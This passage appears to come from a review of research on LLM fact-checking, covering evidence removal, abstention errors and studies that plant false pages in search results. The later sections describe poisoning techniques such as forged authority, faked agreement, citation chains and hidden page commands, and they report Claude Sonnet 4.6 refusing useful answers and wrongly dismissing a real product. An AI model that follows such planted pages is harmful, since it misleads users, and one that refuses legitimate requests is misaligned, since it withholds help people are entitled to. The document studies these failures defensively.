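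REAL also worked on other datasets, although the training used only FEVER. On SciFact, one deletion removed 92% of the model's original accuracy, compared with 48% before training. Standard training improved accuracy on FEVER just as much, so the deletions do not explain that improvement. On Climate-FEVER, the deletions seem to have reduced accuracy, which was 74.9% compared with 84.5% for standard training. The model trained with deletions may have become too ready to abstain when evidence was scattered across several sentences. Deng and colleagues left out claims whose correct label was "not enough information", so the test does not measure how well the model decides when to abstain in general.

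### Corrupting the evidence in four languages

Researchers can delete evidence to test whether a model needs it, or alter it to test whether the model follows it. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, Shah (2026) used 190 claims in each of English, German, Greek and Romanian. The evidence for each claim was a fact-checking article from which GPT-4o mini had removed the sentences that gave away the verdict. Shah then damaged the articles in four ways, at strengths of 40% and 70%, and tested two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

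The mildest corruption replaced some sentences with random ones in the same language. At the 40% level, it lowered Llama's accuracy on German claims from 70.5% to 66.8%. Deleting random sentences lowered it to 49.5%. Deleting the sentences most similar to the claim was generally worse, and on English claims it lowered Llama's accuracy from 80.0% to 55.8%.

Changing important details in those same sentences reduced accuracy by far the most. Llama's accuracy fell to 22.1% in English and 30.5% in German at the 40% level, and to 16.8% and 24.2% at the 70% level. The order of the effects was broadly the same for Qwen. A subtly altered page therefore reduces these models' accuracy more than a missing one, which matters for deliberately planted pages.

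Language affected scores even when the evidence was undamaged. Llama scored only 24.7% in Greek and 17.9% in Romanian. Translating the claims into English raised these scores to 64.2% and 50.5%, still well below its 80.0% on the English claims. Qwen started higher in both languages but gained less from translation, rising from 46.8% to 51.1% for Greek and from 34.2% to 42.6% for Romanian.

Shah counted only "refuted" as a correct answer, so these accuracy figures are closer to the share of claims that a model called "refuted" than to ordinary accuracy. Nearly all the English claims are refuted, but only 109 of the 190 German ones are, and Llama's German score of 70.5% corresponds to 134 claims, which is more than the number refuted. A drop in score could mean that the model accepted the false claim or that it abstained, and abstaining would be the right response if the key sentences were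 missing.

Shah's results may be compatible with Deng and colleagues', even though Llama 3.1 8B often kept its verdict without evidence in one study and readily changed it in the other. A model can use its memory when the text has no answer and follow the text when it contains a clear but false one. The claims also come from different sources. FEVER's come from Wikipedia, whose content models have learned well, while Shah's come from a 2025 collection of European fact-checks that was published after both models were developed.

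### What accuracy rewards

A correct verdict is therefore poor evidence that a model judged its sources well. Even when the model also cites the right evidence, its verdict may not depend on that evidence. Deng and colleagues also used a stricter score, which counts a verdict only if it is correct and the model cites at least one gold sentence. Llama with standard training scored 93.9% on this measure, yet it usually gave the same verdict after the researchers deleted the sentences it had cited.

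A model that uses evidence less can even be more accurate. Suppose the two trained versions of Llama receive decisive evidence for 80% of claims, and that their accuracy after one deletion approximates a0. The version with standard training would score 0.8 × 0.962 + 0.2 × 0.858, or about 94%. The version trained with deletions would score only about 77%, because it would abstain on nearly every claim where the search failed. A developer who looked only at accuracy would choose the version with standard training, although its verdicts are a much weaker sign of whether the search found anything useful.

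Scores for a model's reasoning can also hide problems. When altered evidence cut Llama's English accuracy from 80.0% to 16.8%, DeepSeek R1's score for Llama's explanations fell only from 19 to 15.5 out of 25. Shah suggests that such scores may underestimate the damage. They also measure something different from accuracy, because DeepSeek R1 assessed how well Llama used the evidence it received, and a model can reason well from a false page. Three of the five parts of the score concerned political, cultural and linguistic bias, which altered evidence is unlikely to affect much.

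Developers can learn more by running the same claims with no evidence, with retrieved evidence, with gold evidence and with the gold evidence removed. If a model scores about as well with no evidence as with gold evidence, as Claude Opus 4.8 did, the test set is a weak test of how well the model uses sources. These comparisons give only averages. Pavlíček and colleagues argue that finding where a particular error arose requires a record of which passages the system found, which it passed on and how the model interpreted them.

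## At which step do fact-checking errors arise?

Pavlíček and colleagues kept such a record for 293 claims (100 from FEVER, 93 from FEVER 2.0 and 100 from AVeriTeC). For each claim, they noted whether the gold evidence was in the collection they searched, whether the search returned it and whether it reached the evidence packet. They also saved the model's verdict and the final verdict after the program's checks. This let them find the first step where an error could have begun.

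### One model, two sizes of collection

The researchers checked every claim against a small collection and a full one. The small collections contain only what annotators had marked as evidence. The FEVER claims share 46 passages and the FEVER 2.0 claims share 52, while each AVeriTeC claim has its own set of one to ten questions with the annotators' answers. Because a search returns up to 40 candidates, it was almost certain to find the relevant evidence in these small collections. The full collections contain 20.8 million Wikipedia passages for FEVER and FEVER 2.0, and 72,768 archived web documents for AVeriTeC. Both setups used the same model (Qwen 3.5, with 9 billion parameters) and the same limit of eight passages per packet.

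Of the 293 claims, 228 have gold evidence. The other 65 are Wikipedia claims whose correct label is "not enough information".

The accuracy figures may not apply to new claims, because the researchers used all 293 claims while developing the system. Both collections are closed, so the system never had to handle the live web or pages written to mislead it.

### Errors with the evidence in the packet

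In the small collections, one search put the complete gold evidence into the packet for 226 of the 228 claims. The system still got 62 claims wrong. Two of these had lost part of their evidence when the program chose the passages, and four ended in a technical failure. For the other 56, the verdict was wrong even though the packet contained all the evidence.

The most common error was abstention. In 33 of the 56 cases, the final answer was "not enough information" when the right answer was "supported" or "refuted". The model itself abstained in 15 of these cases. In the other 18, it gave a different verdict, which the program's checking rules changed to "not enough information".

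Some of the model's own abstentions are easy to defend. For example, it did not treat a passage describing *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* as a science-fiction film as refuting the claim that it is a horror film. A film can be both, and FEVER's advice on "Shakira is Canadian" follows the same logic. On AVeriTeC, four of the model's eight abstentions were on claims that began as satire or invented news. The evidence showed this, and the reference label was "refuted", but the model abstained on the grounds that the passages did not address the event itself. In another case, it failed to divide one stated number by another to check a percentage. Anthropic's Claude proposed these finer categories and nobody validated them independently, but the split between 15 and 18 comes directly from the saved replies.

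The Labor Day claim described earlier shows how an error can arise after the model has understood the evidence. The model had the gold sentence and reasoned correctly, but entered the wrong verdict, which the program then changed to "not enough information". Scores for retrieval and accuracy would record a success and a failure on this claim, but would not show where the mistake occurred.

Five of the 33 abstentions followed this pattern. In all five, the model entered "supported" when the right verdict was "refuted". Two of the claims contain a negation, which may have confused the model about whether it was agreeing with the claim or with the evidence. The program would have been right all five times if it had taken the verdict from the model's labels for the passages. The researchers found 27 similar contradictions when they tested ten models, and the passage labels gave the right verdict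 in 19 of them, so a rule that can only abstain discards useful information.

### What the checking rules cost

Three of the program's four rules changed verdicts in the small collections. Each change replaced the model's verdict with "not enough information".

| Rule | Verdicts changed | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one passage's label must match the verdict | 9 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
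| A "conflicting" verdict needs passages on both sides, and the reverse | 5 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| For reported statements, the passages must establish who said what, and when | 10 | 7 | 1 | 2 |

The rules barely changed accuracy on the Wikipedia claims. On AVeriTeC, they reduced the number of correct verdicts from 71 to 65, mostly because of the rule about reported statements.

The program applies that rule whenever a claim contains a word such as "said" or "declared". One claim was that the first coronavirus case in Milwaukee County had been declared as of 11 March 2020. The model refuted it with a passage stating that there were no confirmed cases on that date, but the word "declared" triggered the rule, which blocked the verdict. The program also mistook "states" for a verb in a claim that 35% of revenue goes to states. Because these faults are in one rule, they are weak evidence against checking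 verdicts in general. The other two rules together corrected four verdicts and made three correct ones wrong.

The rules did worse in the full collections, where they made 20 correct verdicts wrong and corrected six. They may still be useful for users who want a passage to support every verdict, but developers need to measure how many correct verdicts the rules make wrong. Pavlíček and colleagues could measure this only because they had saved the verdicts from before the checks.

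### The same claims against the full collections

With the full collections, accuracy fell from 81.0% to 62.0% on FEVER, from 74.2% to 57.0% on FEVER 2.0 and from 65.0% to 36.0% on AVeriTeC.

Nearly all the loss came from claims that should have ended in "not enough information", so missed evidence explains little of it. The system did about as well as before on claims that have evidence, even though the search on Wikipedia found less of that evidence. Complete evidence reached the packet for 109 of 128 claims, down from 127.

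| Correct verdicts | Small collection | Full collection |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER, claims with evidence (66) | 57 | 56 |
| FEVER, "not enough information" (34) | 24 | 6 |
| FEVER 2.0, claims with evidence (62) | 44 | 45 |
| FEVER 2.0, "not enough information" (31) | 25 | 8 |

The small collections had made abstention easy. For 39 of the 65 undecided claims, the collections contained nothing on the claim's subject, and the system got 38 of these right. For the other 26, the collections contained sentences that annotators had marked for a closely related claim, and the system got 11 right. The full Wikipedia collection has pages on the subjects of these claims, and with it the system got 51 of the 65 wrong, answering "supported" or "refuted" for 48 of them.

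The model could apparently recognise passages on the wrong topic, but it often failed to notice when passages on the right topic did not settle the claim. It judged relevance when it needed to judge sufficiency. Better search might not help, because it would return passages even closer to the claim.

Pavlíček and colleagues did not check whether the 48 verdicts were well grounded. FEVER's annotators missed some usable sentences, so a few of these claims may be decidable. But these missed sentences seem unlikely to explain most of the drop from 49 correct abstentions to 14.

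On AVeriTeC, most of the loss came from refuted claims, where correct verdicts fell from 42 to 20 out of 66. This comparison is harder to interpret because two things changed besides the collection's size. The small collections contain answers that annotators wrote knowing the verdict, while the full ones contain ordinary page text. The archive is also incomplete, with every cited page present for only 39 of the 99 claims that cite any. Missing pages can't explain the whole loss, though, because correct verdicts still fell from 26 to 13 on those 39 claims. All the cited pages reached the packet for only six of them.

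The next table shows the first gap in the evidence for each error on a claim that has gold evidence.

| First gap in the evidence | Errors, small collections | Errors, full collections |
|---|---|---|
| Missing from the collection | 0 | 37 |
| In the collection, but not among the search results | 0 | 28 |
| Among the search results, but left out of the packet | 2 | 3 |
| None: technical failure | 4 | 2 |
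| None: wrong verdict despite complete evidence | 56 | 20 |
| Total | 62 | 90 |

A gap does not necessarily cause the error, since the system reached the right verdict on 23 of the 60 AVeriTeC claims with a cited page missing. The last category is also less certain for AVeriTeC in the full collections, because "complete" there means that the packet contained something from every cited page, which may not have been the part that settled the claim.

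### More elaborate searches

A system that misses evidence could search again, and the researchers tried several ways of doing this. In the simplest, the model looks at the packet and may ask for a missing fact, with up to three rounds of searching. In another, it writes up to three questions before searching, then adds follow-up queries for those still unanswered. The most flexible is a search agent, which can make up to six searches and choose which passages to read.

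| Method, full collections | FEVER | FEVER 2.0 | AVeriTeC | Model calls per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One search | 62.0% | 57.0% | 36.0% | 1.0–1.1 |
| One search, run a second time | 66.0% | 51.6% | 38.0% | 1.0–1.1 |
| Follow-up searches on request | 65.0% | 55.9% | 34.0% | 2.3–2.7 |
| Questions written in advance | 63.0% | 57.0% | 37.0% | 4.6 |
| Search agent | 66.0% | 51.6% | 42.0% | 7.7–10.9 |

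A second run of the plain search exactly matched the agent's accuracy on FEVER and FEVER 2.0. On AVeriTeC, the agent's six-point lead over the first run is within the margin of error (−3 to +15 points). On 714 previously unused Wikipedia claims, the agent was right on 54.2% and a single search on 55.7%.

The agent also delivered less of the gold evidence than a single search did. On FEVER, its final packet contained complete evidence for 43 of the 66 claims, compared with 54 for a single search, although it had found complete evidence for 48. In the small collections, 99 of the agent's 193 investigations of Wikipedia claims ended because it repeated an action.

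The researchers also tested a method that uses each answer to write the next query, but only in the small collections. To check whether the founder of Acme was born in France, it would find the founder's name, then the birthplace, then the country. Accuracy fell by 14 to 23 points with this method, partly because any badly formatted intermediate answer counted as a failure. A larger model might follow these steps more reliably.

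Verdicts can change even when the same request is repeated, which affects all these comparisons. When the researchers sent identical requests again, 32 of the 293 verdicts changed in the full collections, compared with 20 in the small ones. Of the 32, 10 went from right to wrong and 11 from wrong to right, so overall accuracy barely changed. Many apparent effects of the search methods were also variation between identical requests. In the small collections, the two simpler methods changed whether a verdict was correct 22 times, but in 21 of those cases the model had received exactly the same text as after a single search.

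The server may have caused identical requests to give different results, since it was reloading the model about a hundred times an hour. When the researchers kept one copy loaded throughout, identical requests almost always gave the same result. They did not establish the cause, however, and one earlier set of changes remains unexplained. A difference of a few points between two fact-checking methods is therefore weak evidence that one is better if each ran only once. With the model kept loaded, follow-up searches corrected seven verdicts and made one correct verdict wrong, which was the only sign that any of the methods helped.

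### Larger models and abstention

Pavlíček and colleagues gave ten models identical packets to test whether these errors were limited to one small model. They counted abstentions on the 215 claims whose right answer was "supported" or "refuted". Qwen 3.5 9B, the model in the main experiment, abstained least, on 17 claims. Its 122-billion-parameter version abstained on 28, Gemma 4 31B on 50 and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B on 82. Most of these abstentions came from the models' own answers, and the checking rules caused the rest. The rules reduced the number of correct verdicts for seven of the ten models, by as many as 15. This test used an older prompt, and the researchers had not checked whether the packets contained complete evidence, so some abstentions may have been justified.

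A companion study, *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026), largely removes that doubt. It gave models 300 AVeriTeC claims with the annotators' evidence, mixed with evidence for other claims. Qwen 3.5 9B judged 186 claims correctly, compared with 156 for the 27-billion-parameter version. The larger model answered "not enough information" 151 times, and the smaller one 93 times. When the larger model gave any other verdict, it was right slightly more often than the smaller one, 81% of the time against 75%.

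The larger model was therefore more cautious, which lowered its accuracy because 210 of the 300 claims have a definite answer. It might have been more accurate than the smaller model if the test had included more undecided claims. The researchers also switched off the models' reasoning output, so the result is little evidence of how the same models would perform with it on.

The researchers then removed the annotators' evidence and left only the passages for other claims. The systems they tested still decided on 7% to 14% of claims, far less often than on the undecided Wikipedia claims. This may be because the remaining passages shared words with the claim but came from the evidence for a different one, while Wikipedia searches return pages about the claim's actual subject. If so, a test of abstention is harder when its irrelevant passages are more closely related to the claim.

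### Relevant evidence that is not enough

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studies the same weakness in question answering. It defines a text as sufficient if it contains enough information to give a plausible, definite answer to the question, even if the text is false. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to answer which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. It would be sufficient if it added that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille.

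Gemini 1.5 Pro classified texts as sufficient or insufficient to answer a question with 93% accuracy on 115 difficult examples. But when Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were given insufficient text, they often answered wrongly instead of abstaining. Retrieved text also made the models abstain less often. Claude abstained on 84% of questions without retrieved text and 52% with it, while Gemini went from 100% to 19%. Some of this drop is desirable, since the text answers some of the questions.

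A system that abstained whenever a model judged the text insufficient would lose many correct answers, because the models were right on 35% to 62% of questions with insufficient text, often from memory. Joren and colleagues instead combined the sufficiency judgment with the model's confidence in its answer to decide when to abstain. This raised the share of correct answers, among those the model gave, by 2% to 10%.

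Training can make models much worse at recognising insufficient evidence. Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, trained small classifiers on scientific claims, using a fixed "no evidence" message as the example of insufficient evidence. The classifiers always labelled this message correctly, but never chose "not enough information" for related passages that left the claim open. Without extra training, Qwen 2.5 7B recognised 96% of 54 human-checked cases of this kind, partly because it used the label too often. After training on the fixed message, it recognised 1%. After training on a mixture of insufficient evidence, it recognised 86% and did not overuse the label.

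The way a program combines passages can also prevent it from abstaining. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) used a classifier that gives each sentence scores for supporting a claim, contradicting it and being neutral. The program then compared only the support and contradiction scores. One claim scored 97% neutral, but the verdict was "support" because the support score was slightly higher than the contradiction score. The method gave a definite verdict on 978 of 1,025 claims that lacked enough evidence. Its accuracy was 27%, while three language models reached 79% to 84% on the same dataset.

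Complete fact-checking systems also have trouble with claims for which the evidence is insufficient or conflicting. *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, 2025) reports that none of the seven competing systems scored above 0.1 on claims labelled "not enough evidence" or "conflicting evidence", while the winner scored 0.40 on refuted claims. These low scores are limited evidence of the problem, because the two labels applied to only about 59 of 1,000 claims and some teams never used them. The score also falls when a system provides inadequate evidence, so it doesn't measure verdict errors alone.

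In a more direct test, the competition's human reviewers read the evidence that systems had retrieved and gave their own verdicts. When they judged the evidence insufficient, the systems had still answered "supported" or "refuted" about 70% of the time. The reviewers rated 79% of the evidence samples as mostly or very relevant, yet 41% of the samples covered little or none of what the annotators had considered necessary. *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (2026), which covers a later competition on claims with images, also reports scores close to zero on both labels. In DeVerna and colleagues' political fact-checking experiment, models gave a definite verdict on about 90% of claims and often failed to abstain when the search had missed the matching fact-check.

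These results are consistent with the finding that models abstain too much, because one model can make both errors. Qwen 3.5 9B abstained when the evidence required an inference it did not make, and gave a verdict when closely related passages did not settle the claim. Making a model more or less cautious overall would reduce one error and increase the other.

### Retrieval or judgement?

Usmanova and colleagues call retrieval the bottleneck, and Deka and Singh call it the weak link. But in Pavlíček and colleagues' small collections, better retrieval could have corrected at most two of the 62 errors on claims with evidence.

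The results differ mainly because the evidence was harder to find in some cases than in others. Usmanova and colleagues' keyword search found about 13% of the gold evidence on AVeriTeC, so replacing its results with gold evidence improved performance by 14 to 22 points across their datasets. In the small collections, search already found almost all the evidence, so a better search could add little.

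Pavlíček and colleagues' AVeriTeC results give a rough idea of how many errors come from poor evidence and how many from other causes. On 100 claims, the system made 64 errors with archived web pages and 35 with the annotators' answers (gold evidence). Better evidence therefore removed slightly less than half of the errors, and the rest came mostly from the model and the checking rules. A stronger model should make fewer of these remaining errors. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, was right on 87.3% of AVeriTeC claims with gold evidence, though with a different sample and prompt.

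The Wikipedia results also count against Usmanova and colleagues' argument that using the same model throughout rules out its reasoning as the cause. There too the model and the claims stayed the same, and accuracy fell mainly because the model gave definite verdicts on claims labelled "not enough information". Gold evidence settles a supported or refuted claim, so the model cannot make this mistake in a test that provides such evidence. Some errors that seem to come from search may therefore occur because the model does not recognise that the search has left the claim unsettled.

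## What happens when a false page reaches the search results?

On the open web, anyone can publish a misleading page and try to get it ranked, which could not happen in Pavlíček and colleagues' closed collections. Several research groups have studied the effects of such pages by adding false ones to search results inside a closed test system, where no real user could find them.

### One false article in an invented web

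For *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) had GPT-5 invent four small webs, with 77 sites and 15,476 articles in total. The articles describe laws, companies and court cases that don't exist, so a model cannot answer questions about them from memory. They also dropped any question that GPT-5 could usually guess without searching, which left 587 questions.

Six OpenAI models answered each question ten times with ordinary search results and ten times with one false article at the top of the first results. Each search returned ten titles with snippets, and the model chose which articles to open. It could search and read for up to 100 rounds, and the true articles were always available.

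One question asks for the maximum penalty under an invented law on AI agents. At least four articles give the right answer, $2.5 million. The false article, which imitates investigative reporting, gives $8.7 million. GPT-4o searched once, read the false article and answered $8.7 million with 90% confidence. In some runs, GPT-5 read five or six articles, including true ones, and still gave the false figure.

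| Model | Accuracy, ordinary results | Accuracy, false article first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |
| o4-mini | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| o1-mini | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The two smallest models got almost nothing right even with ordinary results, so their scores don't measure the false article's effect. The other four lost 23 to 47 points.

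The models barely changed how they searched when the results included a false article. GPT-5 averaged 6.45 tool calls per question with ordinary results and 6.61 with the false article. The models also remained highly confident in their wrong answers, even though they had been prompted to be sceptical, because articles might contain fabrications, and to compare sources where possible.

People did much better than models with the same search tool, answering 98% of questions correctly with ordinary results and 93% with the false article. But this human test covered only 50 questions from one of the four worlds. The same person also seems to have answered each question under both conditions, and may have remembered the true answer from the first attempt. Shah and Ozgur present the test only as proof that the questions are answerable, and it is too small to measure how far people outperform models.

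### Forged authority, apparent agreement and citation chains

*How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of models with a framework called SearchGEO. Its 44 questions ask for recommendations about health, finance, law and consumer technology, such as which supplements help with type 2 diabetes. SearchGEO replaces one to three of the ten results from a real Google search with pages that promote an invented product or service.

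Each of the 13 models was tested on 308 cases, 44 with clean results and 264 with planted pages. The attack success rate is the share of the 264 planted-page cases in which the model recommended the planted product, even with a caveat such as advice to consult a professional.

Three of the six attack conditions imitate a sign of trustworthiness. Forged authority uses one page that looks like the work of an institution or expert. Apparent agreement uses three pages of different kinds, such as a review, a forum thread and a news article, which seem to reach the same conclusion independently. A citation chain also uses three pages, with a review that cites an authoritative-looking page and a forum post that cites both. The other three conditions use hidden text or misleading snippets, and they rarely worked, with average success rates of 0.3% to 2.4%.

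| Model | Forged authority | Apparent agreement | Citation chain | All six conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.0% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 0.8% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 6.8% | 9.1% | 22.7% | 6.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 9.1% | 2.3% | 29.5% | 7.2% |
| Grok 4.3 | 6.8% | 9.1% | 29.5% | 7.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 11.4% | 9.1% | 31.8% | 9.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.2% | 27.3% | 29.5% | 12.5% |
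| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 13.6% | 29.5% | 40.9% | 14.4% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 25.0% | 29.5% | 45.5% | 17.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 22.7% | 34.1% | 61.4% | 20.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.2% | 52.3% | 50.0% | 21.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 25.0% | 45.5% | 75.0% | 25.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 27.3% | 72.7% | 65.9% | 31.4% |
| Average | 14.2% | 24.8% | 37.2% | 13.4% |

The last column understates how well the trust cues work, because half of the conditions it averages almost never succeed. Gemini 3 Flash recommended the planted product in about 55% of the cases with a trust cue. The comparison between cues is also a little uneven, since forged authority used one page and the other two cues used three.

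Attacks that failed by this measure could still influence an answer. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how far it had moved towards the attacker's aim. In 15% of the failed citation chains, the score was at least 0.3 higher than when the tested model was given clean results.

In these tasks, models recommend products rather than judge claims. An invented product has no genuine reviews to contradict the planted ones. But a model can avoid recommending it by choosing brands it already knows, without judging the planted pages. A claim checker can't do this because it has to give a verdict on the planted claim.

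### Accepting fake products and rejecting real ones

A smaller experiment by Chen and colleagues suggests that some models avoided the trap this way. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini to recommend add-ons, called skills, for the open-source AI assistant OpenClaw. The models did this for ten high-stakes tasks, first with clean search results and then with three planted pages that agreed on an invented skill.

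With the planted pages, GPT-5.4-mini recommended the invented skill in all ten cases and supplied the command to install it. In the main test, the same model had recommended planted products in only two of 264 cases. It searched very little there, and Chen and colleagues suggest that GPT models rely on prior knowledge. It presumably knew many established password managers and investment funds but few OpenClaw skills. If so, its low attack success rate in the main test reflects its prior knowledge more than its ability to recognise a false page. This would also help explain why GPT-5 did so badly in the invented webs, where prior knowledge was useless.

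Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected the invented skill every time, but it also gave no useful answer to any of the ten questions when the search results contained no false pages. In eight of those cases, it denied that OpenClaw, a real product, or its skills were a legitimate option. GPT-5.4-mini answered all ten questions well.

The problem seems narrow. Claude made no such mistake in three clean tests on another AI assistant or in eight on ordinary developer tools. When the researchers changed four of the tasks so that the skill only read information instead of acting on it, Claude stopped denying that OpenClaw was legitimate, but it still gave a useful answer to only one of them. Claude's attack success rate of zero in the main table should still be reported with its rate of false rejections, because a model that rejected everything unfamiliar would also score zero. In claim verification, such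 a model would reject true claims whenever the evidence came from a site it didn't know.

### More searching, and when it helps

*SAFESEARCH* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studied how the design of the search system affects the outcome. It tested 17 models on 300 cases, 60 for each of five risks: misinformation, advertising, bias, harmful advice and commands hidden in web pages. Each case added one unreliable page after the genuine results, of which there were usually five.

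In the simplest set-up, the system searches for the user's exact question and passes the results to the model. With the planted false page among those results, GPT-4.1 mini gave the unsafe answer in 90.5% of cases. This fell to 77.8% when the model could choose up to three searches itself, and to 57.4% in a deep-research system, which splits a question into parts and searches in several rounds. GPT-5 gave the unsafe answer in 18.4% of cases in the simplest set-up and 5.0% when it chose its own searches. Without the planted page, models gave the unsafe answer in 0.8% of cases on average.

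Misinformation was the most dangerous of the five risks. In the simplest set-up, it misled GPT-5 in 35.6% of cases, compared with 5.0% for hidden commands. One question was what evidence supports the claim that a new migraine drug, "Neurozap", can severely damage the liver. This resembles claim verification, but the drug appears to be invented, so genuine search results can hardly refute the claim.

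The rates are high partly because the researchers kept only cases in which the unreliable page had misled Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The rates therefore don't measure how persuasive a typical false page would be. The tests also don't measure how often such a page reaches the search results, because they start with it already there. Dong and colleagues had GPT-4.1 assess 8,933 ordinary Google results to estimate how common poor pages are. It classed 4.3% as probable content farms, which mass-produce shallow, though not necessarily false, articles to attract search traffic.

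Raising the limit on searches helped only when the system ran more of them. When GPT-4.1 mini chose its own searches, it gave the unsafe answer in 74.6% of cases with a limit of three, and raising the limit to nine made no difference because the model usually stopped early. When it had to use every search, the rate was 49.9% with three searches and 36.7% with nine. The deep-research system used more of its searches without being forced to, and its rate fell from 63.2% to 57.0% as the limit rose from three to nine. The planted page appeared only in the first search, so each further search diluted it with genuine pages.

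A false page is more likely to mislead a research system when it arrives late. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Is Deep Research Reliable?* with 100 research tasks, two open deep-research systems and three models. When the systems received false documents before starting their research, they adopted the false conclusion in 40.5% of their final reports. The figure was 44.2% when the documents arrived during the research and 85.5% when they arrived just before the system wrote its report.

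### Does the top result matter most?

Shah and Ozgur suspect that models anchor on the top result, treating its rank as a sign that it is reliable. They offer this only as a hypothesis, because their false article always ranked first.

Chen and colleagues varied the position of the planted pages in the search results for one model, Gemini 3 Flash. The attack using apparent agreement succeeded in 77.3% of cases when the pages were at the top, 63.6% in the middle and 76.7% at the bottom. The attack using citation chains succeeded in 69.0%, 64.3% and 65.1%. None of these differences is statistically significant, but each figure comes from only about 44 cases, so the margin of error on a difference is nearly 20 points and a moderate effect could easily be missed.

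Other studies found similar results. In Dong and colleagues' cases, GPT-4.1 mini gave the unsafe answer 94.6% of the time when the planted page came first, 90.1% when it was in the middle and 90.5% when it was last, although rates this high leave little room for a difference. The best evidence comes from Zhu and colleagues, with about 600 reports for each position. The systems adopted the false conclusion in 66.2% of reports when the documents were at the front of the results, 65.5% when spread out and 64.5% when at the back. In a test with product listings, *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads* (2026) found that manipulated items gained most from the top position, with little difference between the middle and bottom.

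First place may therefore give a page a small advantage, but a false page lower down is nearly as harmful in these tests. SearchGEO and SafeSearch usually supply the text of every page with the results, so the model receives the false page wherever it ranks. The top position could matter more in Synthetic Web, where the model sees only titles and snippets, and their order may influence which articles it opens. That influence could explain why GPT-4o stopped after one article, but not why GPT-5 read several true articles and still gave the false figure. Moving the false article to fifth or tenth place in the same invented webs would show how much of the collapse in accuracy is due to rank.

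### Several sources, or one source several times

The number of planted pages had a clearer effect on Gemini 3 Flash. The attack succeeded in 39% of cases with one page from the apparent-agreement set, 55% with two and 77% with three. The success rate rose similarly with citation chains. Repeating a single forged-authority page two or three times made almost no difference.

This seems to contradict Schuster and colleagues' experiments with controlled conflicts, in which repeating one source's table swayed models far more than naming a second source did. One possible reason is that Gemini 3 Flash is newer and much more capable than the open models in those experiments.

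The tasks also differ in how easily repetition can change the result. In the controlled conflicts, the model had only two options, and even small changes in probability counted. A recommendation for an unknown product either appears in the answer or doesn't, and the repeated page has to compete with seven or more genuine results. Repetition could slightly raise the product's probability without the model recommending it.

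In SearchGEO, each page added to the apparent-agreement set has both a new publisher and new text, so the model may be responding to the extra arguments instead of the number of sources. Copies of one page add neither a new publisher nor new text. A better test would give the same model exact copies, reworded copies under one name, and reworded copies under several names.

Zhu and colleagues found a much weaker effect of additional documents. With one false document, 54.7% of reports included its conclusion, compared with none when there was no false document. The rate was 61.0% with three documents and 58.3% with five. These documents all imitated research papers, whereas SearchGEO planted different kinds of pages, whose agreement may look more independent. The model may also matter. When Zhu and colleagues tested Google's Gemini Deep Research, the rate doubled from 27% with one document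 to 54% with three. The clearest increases in both studies were in Google's systems, so other models may not respond to the number of false documents in the same way.

One person can write all the pages that seem to agree, which is also a problem for any method that counts votes among sources.

### False passages and verdicts on claims

Two studies tested claim verification with false or misleading passages. *Worse than Zero-shot?* (2025) introduced RAGuard, a dataset that takes its evidence from Reddit discussions instead of having a model write false pages. The evidence is sorted into supporting, misleading and unrelated posts. When the search could return misleading posts, every system tested did worse than it had with no evidence.

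Some of this loss may have causes other than the misleading content. In Usmanova and colleagues' test, where nobody had planted anything, Claude Opus 4.8 also did much worse with a simple keyword search than with the claim alone. But RAGuard's evidence is closer to what a real search finds than most of the pages in these experiments are, and nobody optimised it to deceive a model.

Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, used 150 AVeriTeC claims and made some of the ten retrieved passages false. They counted how often a model's verdict was wrong, leaving out cases where it abstained. Across five models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the error rate rose from 7.9% with clean evidence to 40.2% with one false passage. Adding more false passages raised it by less, to 55.8% with three and 57.9% with five.

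Newer models did better but still made many errors. When five of the ten passages were false, the error rate was 26.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 39.1% for GPT-5.2 and 52.4% for DeepSeek V3.2. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended a planted product in SearchGEO, so a perfect score on that test doesn't guarantee correct verdicts when half of the evidence is false.

Zhan and colleagues also varied the style of the false passages. Neutral news writing led to the most errors (54.8%), followed by scholarly writing (42.4%) and rumour (36.9%). The order was different in Zhu and colleagues' study, where documents that looked like research papers succeeded most often (61.0%), followed by blogs (53.0%), news articles (44.0%) and social media posts (37.5%). The tasks may explain the difference, since AVeriTeC's claims come from the news, while a research report relies on papers. Khan and colleagues had already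 found that models' preferences among publishers depend on the subject.

Zhan and colleagues also found that models wrongly rejected 14.5% of true claims with cautious wording, such as "results suggest", and 6.8% of those with confident wording, such as "results prove". They call this the "punishment of honesty", but the percentages correspond to only about ten and five wrong verdicts, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

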